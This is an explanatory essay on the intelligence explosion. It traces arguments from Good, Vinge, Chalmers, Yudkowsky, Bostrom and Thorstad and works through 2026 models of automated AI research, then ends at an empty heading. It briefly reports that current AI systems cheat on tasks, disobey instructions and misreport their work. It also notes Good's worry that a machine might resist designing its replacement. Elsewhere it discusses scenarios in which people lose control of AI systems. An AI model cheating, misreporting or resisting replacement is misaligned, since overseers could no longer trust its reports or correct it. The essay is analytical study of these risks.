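# The intelligence explosion and the prospect of humanity being left behind

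## An intelligence explosion and human exclusion: two separate claims

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical runaway process in which AI systems build better AI systems faster and faster. The term comes from the British mathematician Irving John Good, whose paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that "the intelligence of man would be left far behind".

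Good (1962) had sketched the same loop three years earlier. He supposed that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could build one with that of a baby at many times the expense, and one with that of a baby Newton for a little more. They would educate this last machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. An "explosive development in science" would follow.

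Good's 1965 passage joins two claims that need separate treatment. The runaway claim is that machine intelligence will keep increasing itself, though it is disputable whether one better machine would lead to a whole series of them. The exclusion claim is that people, even if they survive, will lose their economic role, their influence over events or their understanding of what is happening. Good's words about human intelligence do not quite amount to the exclusion claim, because people can be outclassed and still have a place. For example, people often own companies whose staff know far more than they do.

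Good had no doubt that an ultraintelligent machine would lead to an intelligence explosion, but he was quite unsure what would become of people. He thought the machine would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, but he also saw a possibility "that the human race will become redundant". He valued it at a "megakeynes", a million times one estimate of what the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth to the world, and said he was uncertain whether that value would be positive or negative. He also called it the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to explain how to control it.

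### Four possible futures

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. The paper's co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic. A related term, takeoff, means the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, which may be fast or slow. Writers differ on what counts as fast. In an example from an older explainer, *Superintelligence FAQ*, AI is still less intelligent than a smart adult in late 2065 and far smarter than Einstein in 2066. The explainer calls this takeoff "moderate" and keeps "fast" for a passage that might last only days, though both would be fast for a legislature or a school system.

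Crossing the speed of AI progress with the fate of people gives four futures.

| | People included | People excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | AI research runs away within a year or so, and people who still direct the systems receive decades of medical and technical advances at once. | The same runaway produces systems that nobody can oversee, and the important decisions leave human hands before most governments have understood the change. |
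| Slow | AI improves over several decades while laws, schools and jobs change with it, and people go on earning, voting and deciding. | AI improves no faster than before, but companies and governments replace one group of workers and officials after another until nobody in power needs human labour or consent. |

None of the four is contradictory, so neither claim implies the other. Chan and colleagues describe both benefit and disaster as possible results of the same explosion. Medical cures could arrive years or decades early, but people could also lose control of the systems, which at the extreme could lead to "the marginalization or extinction of humanity".

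Doubts about speed do not settle whether humans will be excluded either. The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam sets out a sceptic's view of self-improving AI in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), and a reader could accept all of it and still expect the outcome in the bottom right-hand corner of the table. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, points out that AI could overtake people gradually, one ability after another, without an explosion. She argues that systems smarter than people could threaten human survival whether or not they came from rapid self-improvement. She thinks an explosion would increase the danger, because guardrails that might work during a slow takeoff could fail in a fast one. That seems right, because although the two claims are logically independent, a fast takeoff leaves less time to arrange for people to keep a place.

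### How developers build AI systems

The leading AI systems are neural networks, very large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers or more. Training sets those numbers. During pre-training, a computer gives the network a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the prediction. It repeats this across an enormous body of text. Post-training then turns the result into a usable assistant or worker. Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning, in which the system attempts a problem many times, an automatic check marks each attempt, and the training process strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. This method suits mathematics and programming, where checking an answer is quick and easy.

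Progress depends on three main inputs, two of which are computing power and algorithms. Computing power, or "compute", comes from specialised chips in data centres. Developers use it to train new systems, to run finished ones, and to run the experiments that tell them which ideas work (research compute). A large training run can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Algorithms are the methods developers use to train and run a system. A method that halves the computing power needed for a given level of ability doubles algorithmic efficiency. If the saving is in running the system, the same chips can run twice as many copies.

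The remaining input is data, which at first was mostly internet text and demonstrations by human experts but now includes a growing share of material generated by AI systems. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. This expected shortage is one reason developers have turned to generated data and automatic checking.

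A language model on its own only produces text. An agent is a language model combined with software that turns its output into actions, such as running a program or opening a file, and feeds the results back so the model can choose the next step. An agent can attempt most of the work of AI research because nearly all of it happens on a computer. A researcher has an idea, writes code to test it, runs an experiment, reads the results and decides what to try next.

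An intelligence explosion is one possible result of recursive self-improvement, a term the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord uses broadly. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) applies it to everything from AI systems that give human researchers a little help to systems that do all the work of designing their successors, including cases where the gains soon fizzle out.

AI can drive the loop through hardware, by helping to design or manufacture better chips, or through software, by improving algorithms, data and code. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because developers can use an improved system for research almost immediately, while new chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction. A software-driven explosion would be one produced by software gains alone, with the stock of chips roughly constant.

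Ord calls the time it takes to go round the loop once the "generation time". An agent can redesign the software around it in seconds. Designing a better method of pre-training takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades.

### Four kinds of growth

"Exponential" describes a pattern of growth that even a slow process can follow, though people often use the word to mean "very fast". Take some measure of AI ability. With linear growth, it gains the same amount every month. With exponential growth, it gains the same percentage every month. With super-exponential growth, the percentage itself keeps rising, for example from 10% in the first month to 20% in the second and 30% in the third.

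| Month | Steady: +10 | Exponential: +10% | Super-exponential: +10%, +20%, +30% and so on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 120 | 121 | 132 |
| 3 | 130 | 133 | 172 |
| 4 | 140 | 146 | 240 |
| 12 | 220 | 314 | about 31,000 |

The columns are hard to tell apart for the first two months. After a year, the last column is about a hundred times the exponential one. But its value is still finite in every month, however far anyone extends it.

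Singular growth is the special case where the model reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord illustrates it with a 1985 calculation by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that computers double in speed every two years, and that AI systems running on those computers take over the work of improving them. The first doubling takes two years. The AI systems then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, then three months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on adds up to four years, so in this calculation infinitely many doublings fit into that time and the speed becomes infinite at the end of it.

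This result depends on the intervals shrinking quickly enough. If every trip round the loop takes at least some minimum time, even a single second, only finitely many trips fit before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so the total stays finite no matter how large the gains are. The same is true if the intervals shrink too slowly. If successive trips took 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, infinitely many trips would take infinitely long. If the intervals shrink fast enough, even a fixed gain of one unit per trip is enough to reach infinity in finite time. Ord concludes that super-exponential growth without a singularity is the normal case for a real feedback loop, since training runs and experiments are unlikely to take almost no time.

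Ord also doubts that anyone in the field expects AI capability to become infinite. Such a formula can describe part of the growth and then fail. He thinks a plausible explosion would start with exponential progress at human speed, become super-exponential as AI shortens the generation time, settle into a much faster exponential at machine speed, and finally level off. That would be enough to compress years of progress into months without capability ever becoming infinite. If capability had been doubling once a year and began to double once a month, ten years of progress would take ten months.

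Whether growth is linear or exponential depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess players' strength is usually expressed in Elo ratings, which are logarithms of a more basic measure of strength. A program that gains 100 Elo points every year improves linearly on that scale, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent multiply by the same factor each year, which is exponential growth. Since there is no agreed scale of intelligence, a claim that AI is improving "exponentially" means little unless it specifies what is being measured.

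### The word "singularity"

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a formula breaks down, for instance because its value goes to infinity. The word's use for the human future goes back to a conversation between John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician and computing pioneer, and his friend Stanislaw Ulam. Ulam described it in an obituary, *John von Neumann* (1958). They discussed the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. Ulam's account is a single sentence, and it is unclear from it which of them chose the word. It expresses a worry about technology in general and doesn't mention a machine that designs its successor.

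Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction novelist, linked the word "singularity" to machine intelligence. In a 2001 interview that appears in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he recalled first using "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. In a short piece in *Omni* magazine in January 1983, he compared the arrival of intelligences greater than our own to the centre of a black hole, and said the world after this transition would be beyond human understanding.

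Vinge (1993) gives a fuller statement in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a talk for a NASA-sponsored symposium. Vinge noted that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of ordinary progress. Vinge himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it, he argued, society would only get a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed. He thought Good had understood the runaway growth of machine intelligence but had not pursued its most disturbing consequence, which was that an ultraintelligent machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

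Vinge thus used one word, "singularity", for both the runaway and the end of the human era, and much of the later writing has kept them together. His essay also gives a reason to separate them. He expected that one early symptom would be automation taking over higher and higher-level jobs, leaving the truly productive work to an ever smaller elite. On this account, a good deal of exclusion happens before any runaway starts.

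### AI in December 2026

Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. As of December 2026, AI systems exceed most experts at some demanding tasks and still fail at others. In late November, an Anthropic mathematician working with the company's AI model Claude released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 28 November 2026) lists the proof among the events of a single week, along with rival proofs by Anthropic and OpenAI, released five hours apart, of a 47-year-old conjecture about the limits of computation. Chan and colleagues wrote in September that the best systems complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, up from a few seconds in 2023. They cite Anthropic's figures that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code by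 May 2026, and that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. The same systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misreport their work, and OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging problems that the company's experienced researchers can solve. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a November estimate by the testing organisation METR that Anthropic's systems gained as much on benchmarks in the past year as they would earlier have gained in two. That is a marked acceleration, but well short of making years of progress in months. Chan and colleagues judged in September that the productivity gains from automating AI research had not yet reached the level needed to set off an explosion, but that the gains from newer systems were probably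 approaching it.

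## The original argument: machines that design better machines

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion takes up a few lines, and he left several steps out. An earlier version is blunter still. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), Good wrote that once a machine is good enough, people can put it to work designing an even better one, and that an "explosion" will then clearly occur. With the missing steps filled in, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

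1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine, which far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the ultraintelligent machine can design a better machine than any person can.
4. People designed the ultraintelligent machine. A machine better than anything people can design is therefore better than the ultraintelligent machine itself.
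5. The machine will use this ability, or somebody will make it do so.
6. The same holds for each successor, and the improvements do not dwindle away.
7. So machine intelligence will rise far beyond the human level.

Step 4 comes from the philosopher David Chalmers, whose paper *The Singularity* (2010) is the most careful statement of the argument. Good considered step 5 in 1962. He worried that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. He offered no support for step 6, which is the subject of most of the later dispute.

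Step 1 is stronger than the argument requires. A machine that was very bad at poetry and law could still start the process if it was good enough at designing AI systems.

### Vinge's routes and dates

Vinge described four routes to superhuman intelligence in his 1993 essay. Computers might "wake up" as superhumanly intelligent minds, or large computer networks might do so together with their users. People might become so closely linked to computers that the combination counted as superhuman. Biologists might find ways to improve the human brain. Vinge suspected that enhancing people would be much easier than building AI from scratch, because people already have working minds.

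The essay's abstract predicts that humanity will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence "within thirty years", which meant by 2023. The main text gives the window from 2005 to 2030 already mentioned. He added these dates because a colleague had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent the past thirty years promising it in thirty years. He based his forecasts mostly on the steady improvement of computer hardware, though he expected the software to involve many false starts. The 2023 date passed without a machine that surpassed people overall, but the wider window has four years left.

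Vinge thought prediction would fail past that point because machines would solve problems much faster than people. Animals can adapt, but often no faster than natural selection works. People can try out possibilities in their heads, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. Machines that ran such trials at far higher speeds would leave people roughly where animals are now, he argued, and forecasts based on human history would be useless. He also distinguished a faster mind from a better one, and doubted that a dog would reach any human insight by thinking for a thousand years.

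This is a good reason to doubt that people could foresee a superior mind's ideas, but they might still foresee other things about it. For example, a weak chess player can predict who will win against a grandmaster without being able to predict the grandmaster's moves.

Vinge also doubted that people would decline to build such machines. He thought every advance in automation brought such a large competitive advantage that a law against it would merely ensure that somebody else got there first. He acknowledged that he might be wrong if brains were far more powerful than most researchers believed. In that case, nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips, and hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s. In fact, chips went on gaining transistors for at least two more decades.

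### Chalmers and the proportionality thesis

Chalmers replaced Good's single leap with three levels. "AI" means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" means one more intelligent than any human. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He argued that AI will arrive within centuries, AI+ within decades of AI, and AI++ within decades of AI+. Each claim is conditional on the absence of "defeaters", which are anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create others, such as a war, a ban or lack of interest.

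For the first claim, he argued that since evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, engineers should be able to produce it too. The move from AI to AI+ depends on whether the method used to create AI is easy to extend. He observed that sexual reproduction isn't, because having better sex doesn't make the children geniuses. Similarly, a more accurate copy of a human brain wouldn't be smarter than the original. But if AI comes from a learning process, developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Today's leading systems do come from a learning process, and developers have extended it many times.

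To get from AI+ to AI++, Chalmers relied on what he called the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose human designers build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves. If the thesis holds, that machine is also 10% better at design, so its successor is another 10% more intelligent, and so on. If a 10% gain in intelligence instead brings only a 5% gain in design ability, the next machine is only 5% more intelligent, and the one after that 2.5%.

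| Generation | Each gain equals the last | Each gain is nine-tenths of the last | Each gain is half the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 120 | 116 |
| 4 | 146 | 139 | 120 |
| 10 | 259 | 188 | 121 |
| 49 | about 10,700 | 264 | 121 |

In the proportional case, intelligence passes a hundred times the human level at the forty-ninth generation. When each gain is half the one before, it never gets above about 121. Even when each gain is nine-tenths of the one before, it levels off at about 265. Yet every machine in all three columns builds a machine better than itself, so that alone can't establish an explosion.

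The size of the first gain matters much less than whether later gains keep up with it. A steady gain of 5% per generation would also produce a hundredfold increase, after 95 generations instead of the 49 needed at 10%. As Chalmers noted, the thesis only has to hold for enough generations to reach AI++.

He had two reasons for thinking it might. First, he thought a 10% gain in the relevant abilities would probably lead to many intellectual breakthroughs, which would make the next gain larger than 10%. Second, he thought the computing pioneer Alan Turing was better at design than an average person by a fairly small margin, but that this margin was enough to produce a computer rather than "nothing of importance". He still considered diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle within the technology itself. He thought an explosion was most likely to be prevented by people or machines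 choosing not to continue.

### Yudkowsky on returns to thinking

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treated the same problem as one about investment. He imagined an AI system that uses its thinking to get better algorithms or more computing power, which then let it do more thinking. The outcome depends on the return on each round of investment.

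He illustrated this with the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. Physicists use k for the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. In Chicago k was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. The doubling took that long only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same k, the doubling time would have been a tenth of a second. The speed of an intelligence explosion would likewise depend on the return per round and the length of a round, which Ord calls the generation time.

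Yudkowsky set out three cases. With k below 1, there is an "intelligence fizzle", in which millions of artificial geniuses achieve only slightly more than one would. With k just above 1, AI gradually speeds up the growth of the world economy, a view he attributed to the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky expected k to be well above 1 and the rounds of improvement to be short, since a system could rewrite its code or rent more computers without waiting for a new chip factory.

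Yudkowsky's main evidence was human evolution. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. If the benefits of extra thinking had diminished rapidly, the brain should have shrunk to save energy whenever it evolved to work more efficiently. Instead it grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. The later stages of human evolution also didn't take ten times as long as the earlier ones. All this happened even though evolution is very slow. A mutation with a 3% advantage has only about a 6% chance of spreading through a whole population, and in a population of 500,000 it needs about 875 generations to do so. Engineers can plan ahead, so Yudkowsky expected them to make comparable improvements more easily, although evolution has a head start of millions of years.

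He then imagined a system that designs its own improvements. Natural selection improved the human brain from outside, with fairly steady gains. An AI system that improves itself would get better at doing so as it got smarter, so the same steady progress would accelerate.

The fossils are evidence against the strongest form of the fizzle, in which every modest gain in intelligence requires an exponential increase in hardware, because humans did not need brains a hundred times larger than their ancestors'. They are weaker evidence for an explosion, partly because skulls and stone tools are a poor measure of intelligence. Selection for intelligence also probably grew stronger over time, as Yudkowsky accepted, and that could hide some diminishing returns. Finally, the fossil record stops at the human level, so it doesn't cover the higher levels of intelligence that the dispute is about.

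### Bostrom's takeoff equation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the problem into an equation. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, wrote:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of design effort going into a system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. Bostrom called the equation "merely qualitative", because nobody had units for its terms. He used it mainly to describe how the source of most of the effort shifts from human researchers to the system itself. After this point, which he called the crossover, any gain in the system's intelligence also increases the effort going into the next gain.

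If design effort is proportional to intelligence (I), the outcome then depends on recalcitrance. If recalcitrance is constant, intelligence grows at a rate proportional to I, which is exponential growth. Benthall (2017) worked out in *Don't Fear the Reaper* that if recalcitrance rises in proportion to I, it cancels the increase in design effort and growth is only linear. If recalcitrance falls as 1/I, the growth rate is proportional to I², and intelligence becomes infinite in finite time.

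Bostrom's own example of falling recalcitrance starts with a system whose capacity doubles every 18 months under constant outside effort. Now let the system add its own effort, which equals the outsiders' at the start and grows with I. Setting I at 1 to begin with and measuring time t in months,

dI/dt = (ln 2 / 18) × I × (1 + I)

The solution is I = x / (2 − x), where x = 2^(t/18). Intelligence doubles after seven and a half months instead of 18. It passes a thousand times its starting level just before month 18, when x reaches 2 and the formula gives infinity.

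So the equation can't settle the dispute until someone finds out how recalcitrance behaves. Bostrom had several reasons to expect it to be low around the human level. The project could buy more computers. A single missing insight might be all that was holding the system back. A system that read with the understanding of a ten-year-old, but at machine speed, might master the Library of Congress in a few weeks. A participant in *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group on this chapter, objected that developers would probably have used up such easy gains before reaching the human level. That largely happened with reading, since developers trained language models on much of the internet when the models were still far below human ability.

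Benthall argued that recalcitrance must eventually rise, at least for the task of making predictions. A system's calculations can't exceed perfect accuracy or run faster than its hardware allows, and it has to get better data from the outside world. These limits are real, but Benthall did not estimate how far below them a system would start.

### Whether intelligence is one quantity, and whether design ability follows it

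Everyone above writes as if intelligence were a single number. Chalmers saw the problem with this and offered a version of the argument that avoids the assumption. It needs only some ability that increases the power to create systems with more of that ability, and he suggested programming. If other abilities that people care about, such as scientific reasoning, tend to rise with programming ability, they will explode along with it.

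This version fits the AI of 2026 much better. Today's systems beat most experts at some demanding tasks and fail at others, and no single score describes this mix well. The runaway claim depends on skill at AI research. It is a separate question how far skill in politics or moral judgement would rise with it, and Chalmers expected the case to be weaker for wisdom than for calculation.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the link between intelligence and design ability. He points out that many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but much less capable of designing a computer. Chalmers's example also comes from the beginning of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries, so we can learn little from it about the hundredth round of improvement. Both points seem right, and one brilliant designer is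 weak evidence that greater intelligence generally brings greater design ability.

Thorstad adds that Turing's machines had no obvious ability to design anything. That was a fair objection to the example, but it doesn't apply to current AI. Anthropic's systems already help design their successors, though this doesn't show that their contribution grows in proportion to their ability.

### Whether the steps stay large

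Thorstad has five objections to the idea that they do. First, he argues that a claim of sustained accelerating growth needs extraordinary evidence, because growth that looks explosive often slows down. A well-known 1960 model predicted that world population would become infinite by 2026. Demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion. Bostrom conceded that a transition as fast as the one he expected has no precedent outside myth and religion.

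This is a good reason for doubt, but how much depends on the available evidence. Thorstad called the growth assumptions "scientifically implausible" in his 2022 working paper of the same title, but "undersupported" in the published version. His arguments fit the milder word better, and new evidence could strengthen the case for the assumptions.

Thorstad's next objection is that good ideas get harder to find. Drug companies got more than forty new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Research productivity in the chip industry fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with machines wouldn't help, because the difficulty lies in the problems themselves.

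One reply is Yudkowsky's evidence from evolution, which has the weaknesses already described. A better reply is that the chip industry kept up exponential progress throughout this period by greatly increasing its research effort. It had to hire and train people, whereas an AI company can copy its AI researchers. Harder problems would stop an explosion only if their difficulty grew faster than the research effort.

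Thorstad also uses the chip figures against Bostrom, who had assumed that chips improved under roughly constant effort. He is right that the effort rose, but the correction matters less than he thinks. A doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies capacity about three million times, while effort rose only eighteenfold. So although each doubling took more effort, the effort per additional transistor fell more than a hundred-thousandfold. If intelligence rose in proportion to the number of transistors, Bostrom's equation would still reach infinity at a finite date.

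Thorstad's stronger objection is that intelligence doesn't grow in proportion to the number of transistors on a chip. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, where exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvements.

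The chess and Go results are less damaging to the argument than they look, because Elo ratings are logarithmic. This doesn't apply to the weather forecasting results. Thorstad invites his opponents to name a measure of performance that does grow exponentially. One candidate now is the time human experts need for the AI research tasks that the best systems can complete. The figures from Chan and colleagues imply that this time grew roughly a thousandfold or more between 2023 and 2026. But developers also used far more computing power over those years, so the growth doesn't show that AI systems could keep up the pace on their own.

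Thorstad also objects that there are physical limits to growth. Transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom, and energy and money are finite. Chalmers agreed that physics sets a ceiling but saw little reason to think that human minds are near it. Bostrom's hardware comparison supports Chalmers, since neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor runs at about two billion cycles a second. Speed isn't the same as intelligence, but the gap suggests that intelligence could grow far beyond the human level before reaching physical limits.

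The remaining objection is that bottlenecks limit how much AI research can speed up. If engineers speed up nine-tenths of a process as much as they like but can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Thorstad takes this as evidence against a singularity, by which he means sustained growth until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. But a tenfold speed-up in AI research would still fit ten years of progress into one, which is enough for an intelligence explosion as Chan and colleagues define it.

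## The case that automated AI research would run away

Newer versions of Good's argument are based on research labour, meaning the total amount of useful AI research that people and machines can do, instead of a general measure of intelligence. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, asked what would happen if AI systems took over all of this work while the stock of chips stayed the same. Chan and colleagues made the case again in September 2026 with newer data. The two papers aren't independent, since Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson co-wrote both.

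As AI systems take over research tasks from people, the research workforce grows. This larger workforce finds better software, which lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, and the cycle repeats. Human research lacks this feedback loop because a discovery about neural networks doesn't create more human researchers.

Other technologies have had feedback loops without running away, such as engineers using computers to design better chips. Chan and colleagues think AI research may differ because machines would do so much more of the work. If software does a tenth of a job, doubling the software's speed shortens the whole job by only 5%, but if it does the entire job, the time halves.

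They also think companies may automate AI research before most other work, because it has many clear measures of success and the companies know their own working methods well. By METR's measure, the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024. If this trend continued, by mid-2028 AI systems could complete projects that take people several months.

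### The size of the workforce

Chan and colleagues estimate how many AI researchers one company could run. AI systems produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 5 × 10⁵ tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which the paper treats as one researcher's working day. So:

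10¹³ tokens a day / (5 × 10⁵ tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10⁷ researchers

The central estimate is 20 million. The paper allows for a day of work taking ten times more or fewer tokens, which gives a range from 2 million to 200 million. The leading companies employ thousands of researchers today.

The estimate depends on expert-level systems costing about as much to run as current ones. It also depends on OpenAI giving research all the computing power it has for running its models, with none left for customers. If the company gave research a tenth of that power, the middle figure would be 2 million.

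Eth and Davidson point out a larger uncertainty, which is that the first systems able to do all AI research might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought. Even 10 million copies would then do only as much work as a few thousand people, and the AI workforce would start out about as productive as the human one.

They don't expect it to stay that small. They estimate that software improvements double the efficiency of AI systems about every six months, which is a fourfold gain each year. At that rate, a thousandfold shortfall would take five years to close, but they expect partly automated research to raise the rate before then. Chan and colleagues cite figures showing that the price of running a model at a given level of ability has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. If software alone produced such gains, the workforce would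 grow a hundredfold in eight months to two years. The real time would be longer because cheaper hardware accounts for some of the fall, but the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow a hundredfold.

Eth and Davidson guess that the extra researchers might cut the doubling time for efficiency from six months to one or two. Chan and colleagues consider the reverse and say progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers as today, or if they worked a tenth as fast. This is weaker support for a large speedup than it looks, because cutting a team to a tenth of its size can stop essential work, while a team ten times larger may just duplicate its own efforts.

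### Growing labour against harder problems

Even an enormous workforce will slow down if the remaining problems get harder quickly enough. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a toy model in which each AI researcher writes one paper a month. After a certain number of papers, the software becomes twice as efficient, so the same chips can run twice as many researchers. The model starts with one researcher, and the first doubling takes two papers. Each later doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before in one version of the model, and one and a half times as many in the other.

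| Doubling | Researchers | Papers needed (×3) | Months taken | Papers needed (×1.5) | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3rd | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 4th | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Problems get harder in both versions. In the first, they get harder faster than the workforce grows, so progress peters out, while in the second the workforce grows fast enough for progress to speed up. If the number of papers doubled with each step, progress would hold steady at two months per step.

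Chan and colleagues express the same contest with an equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of effective research labour. λ (lambda) measures how strongly progress responds to extra labour, and β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage rate at which software improves:

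growth rate = A^(−β) × E^λ

With a fixed human staff, E stays the same. Each doubling of A then divides the growth rate by 2^β, so progress slows down. Under full automation, labour grows along with the software. If software that is twice as good provides twice as much labour, then E = kA for some constant k, and the equation becomes:

growth rate = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of software now multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, because there is more labour, and divides it by 2^β, because ideas are harder to find. Progress therefore accelerates if the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, are above 1. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if r is below 1, growth slows.

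A big enough initial jump in the pace of software progress could compress years of progress into one, even if the pace then slows. Eth and Davidson suppose that the first doubling after full automation takes a month. If r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still improves about thirtyfold in the first year. They consider this roughly similar to the current yearly improvement in the best AI systems, including the part that comes from more and better chips. In a more extreme case, the first doubling takes three days and r is 0.9. The first year then brings about five years of progress at today's rate, even though each doubling takes longer than the one before.

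### Ten times the pace in 17 months

Chan and colleagues also work through a case in which r is above 1. They take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three areas of AI research. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone take to double training efficiency.

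| Doubling | Months it takes | Months since the start | Software quality afterwards | Pace afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2 times | 1.3 times |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.5 | 8 times | 2.3 times |
| 5th | 1.5 | 14.0 | 32 times | 3.9 times |
| 7th | 0.9 | 16.0 | 128 times | 6.6 times |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17.2 | 512 times | 11.4 times |

After about 17 months, AI progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. If the doublings kept shortening this way, software quality would become infinite around month 19, so the formula must fail fairly soon after progress reaches that speed. Chan and colleagues accept that it breaks down eventually, because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware speed is limited.

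The result depends on several assumptions, including that r stays constant and that nothing else slows the research, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments. The central estimates of r for the three areas lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the plausible ranges for two of them include values below 1. From the third doubling onwards, each doubling takes less time than a large training run does now, so much of the progress would have to come from shorter training runs or from improving models after pre-training.

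The step from better software to more labour is also less certain than it looks. If a gain halves the cost of running AI researchers, a company can run twice as many, and E doubles. But the estimates of r come from gains in training efficiency, which mostly give a company better researchers instead of more of them. Nobody knows how many extra researchers a given improvement in quality is worth. Chan and colleagues call the assumption that the two rise in proportion "potentially questionable". It could overstate the value of better researchers, but it could also understate it, since many mediocre researchers may never replace one genius.

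The speed of the acceleration depends on the gap between λ and β as well as on their ratio. A λ of 1.40 implies that doubling the researchers multiplies the pace by about 2.6, which seems inconsistent with the paper's warning that extra researchers may duplicate each other's work. If λ were 1 or 0.7 and r stayed the same, there would still be an explosion, but the tenfold pace would arrive after about 23 or 32 months, respectively, instead of 17.

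The assumption that the first doubling takes 4.5 months may be too cautious, because it is based on the present rate, with people still doing much of the research. If millions of AI researchers first cut that time to one month, as Eth and Davidson think possible, the same values of λ and β would bring progress to ten times today's pace in about ten weeks.

Eth and Davidson put the chance of a software-driven explosion at between 30% and 60%, given full automation, a fixed stock of chips and no interference from society. A follow-up paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), gives a 60% chance that such an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress at the current pace into one year. These figures depend heavily on judgements about quantities that nobody has measured well, but they are far too high to ignore.

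### The analogy with mathematics

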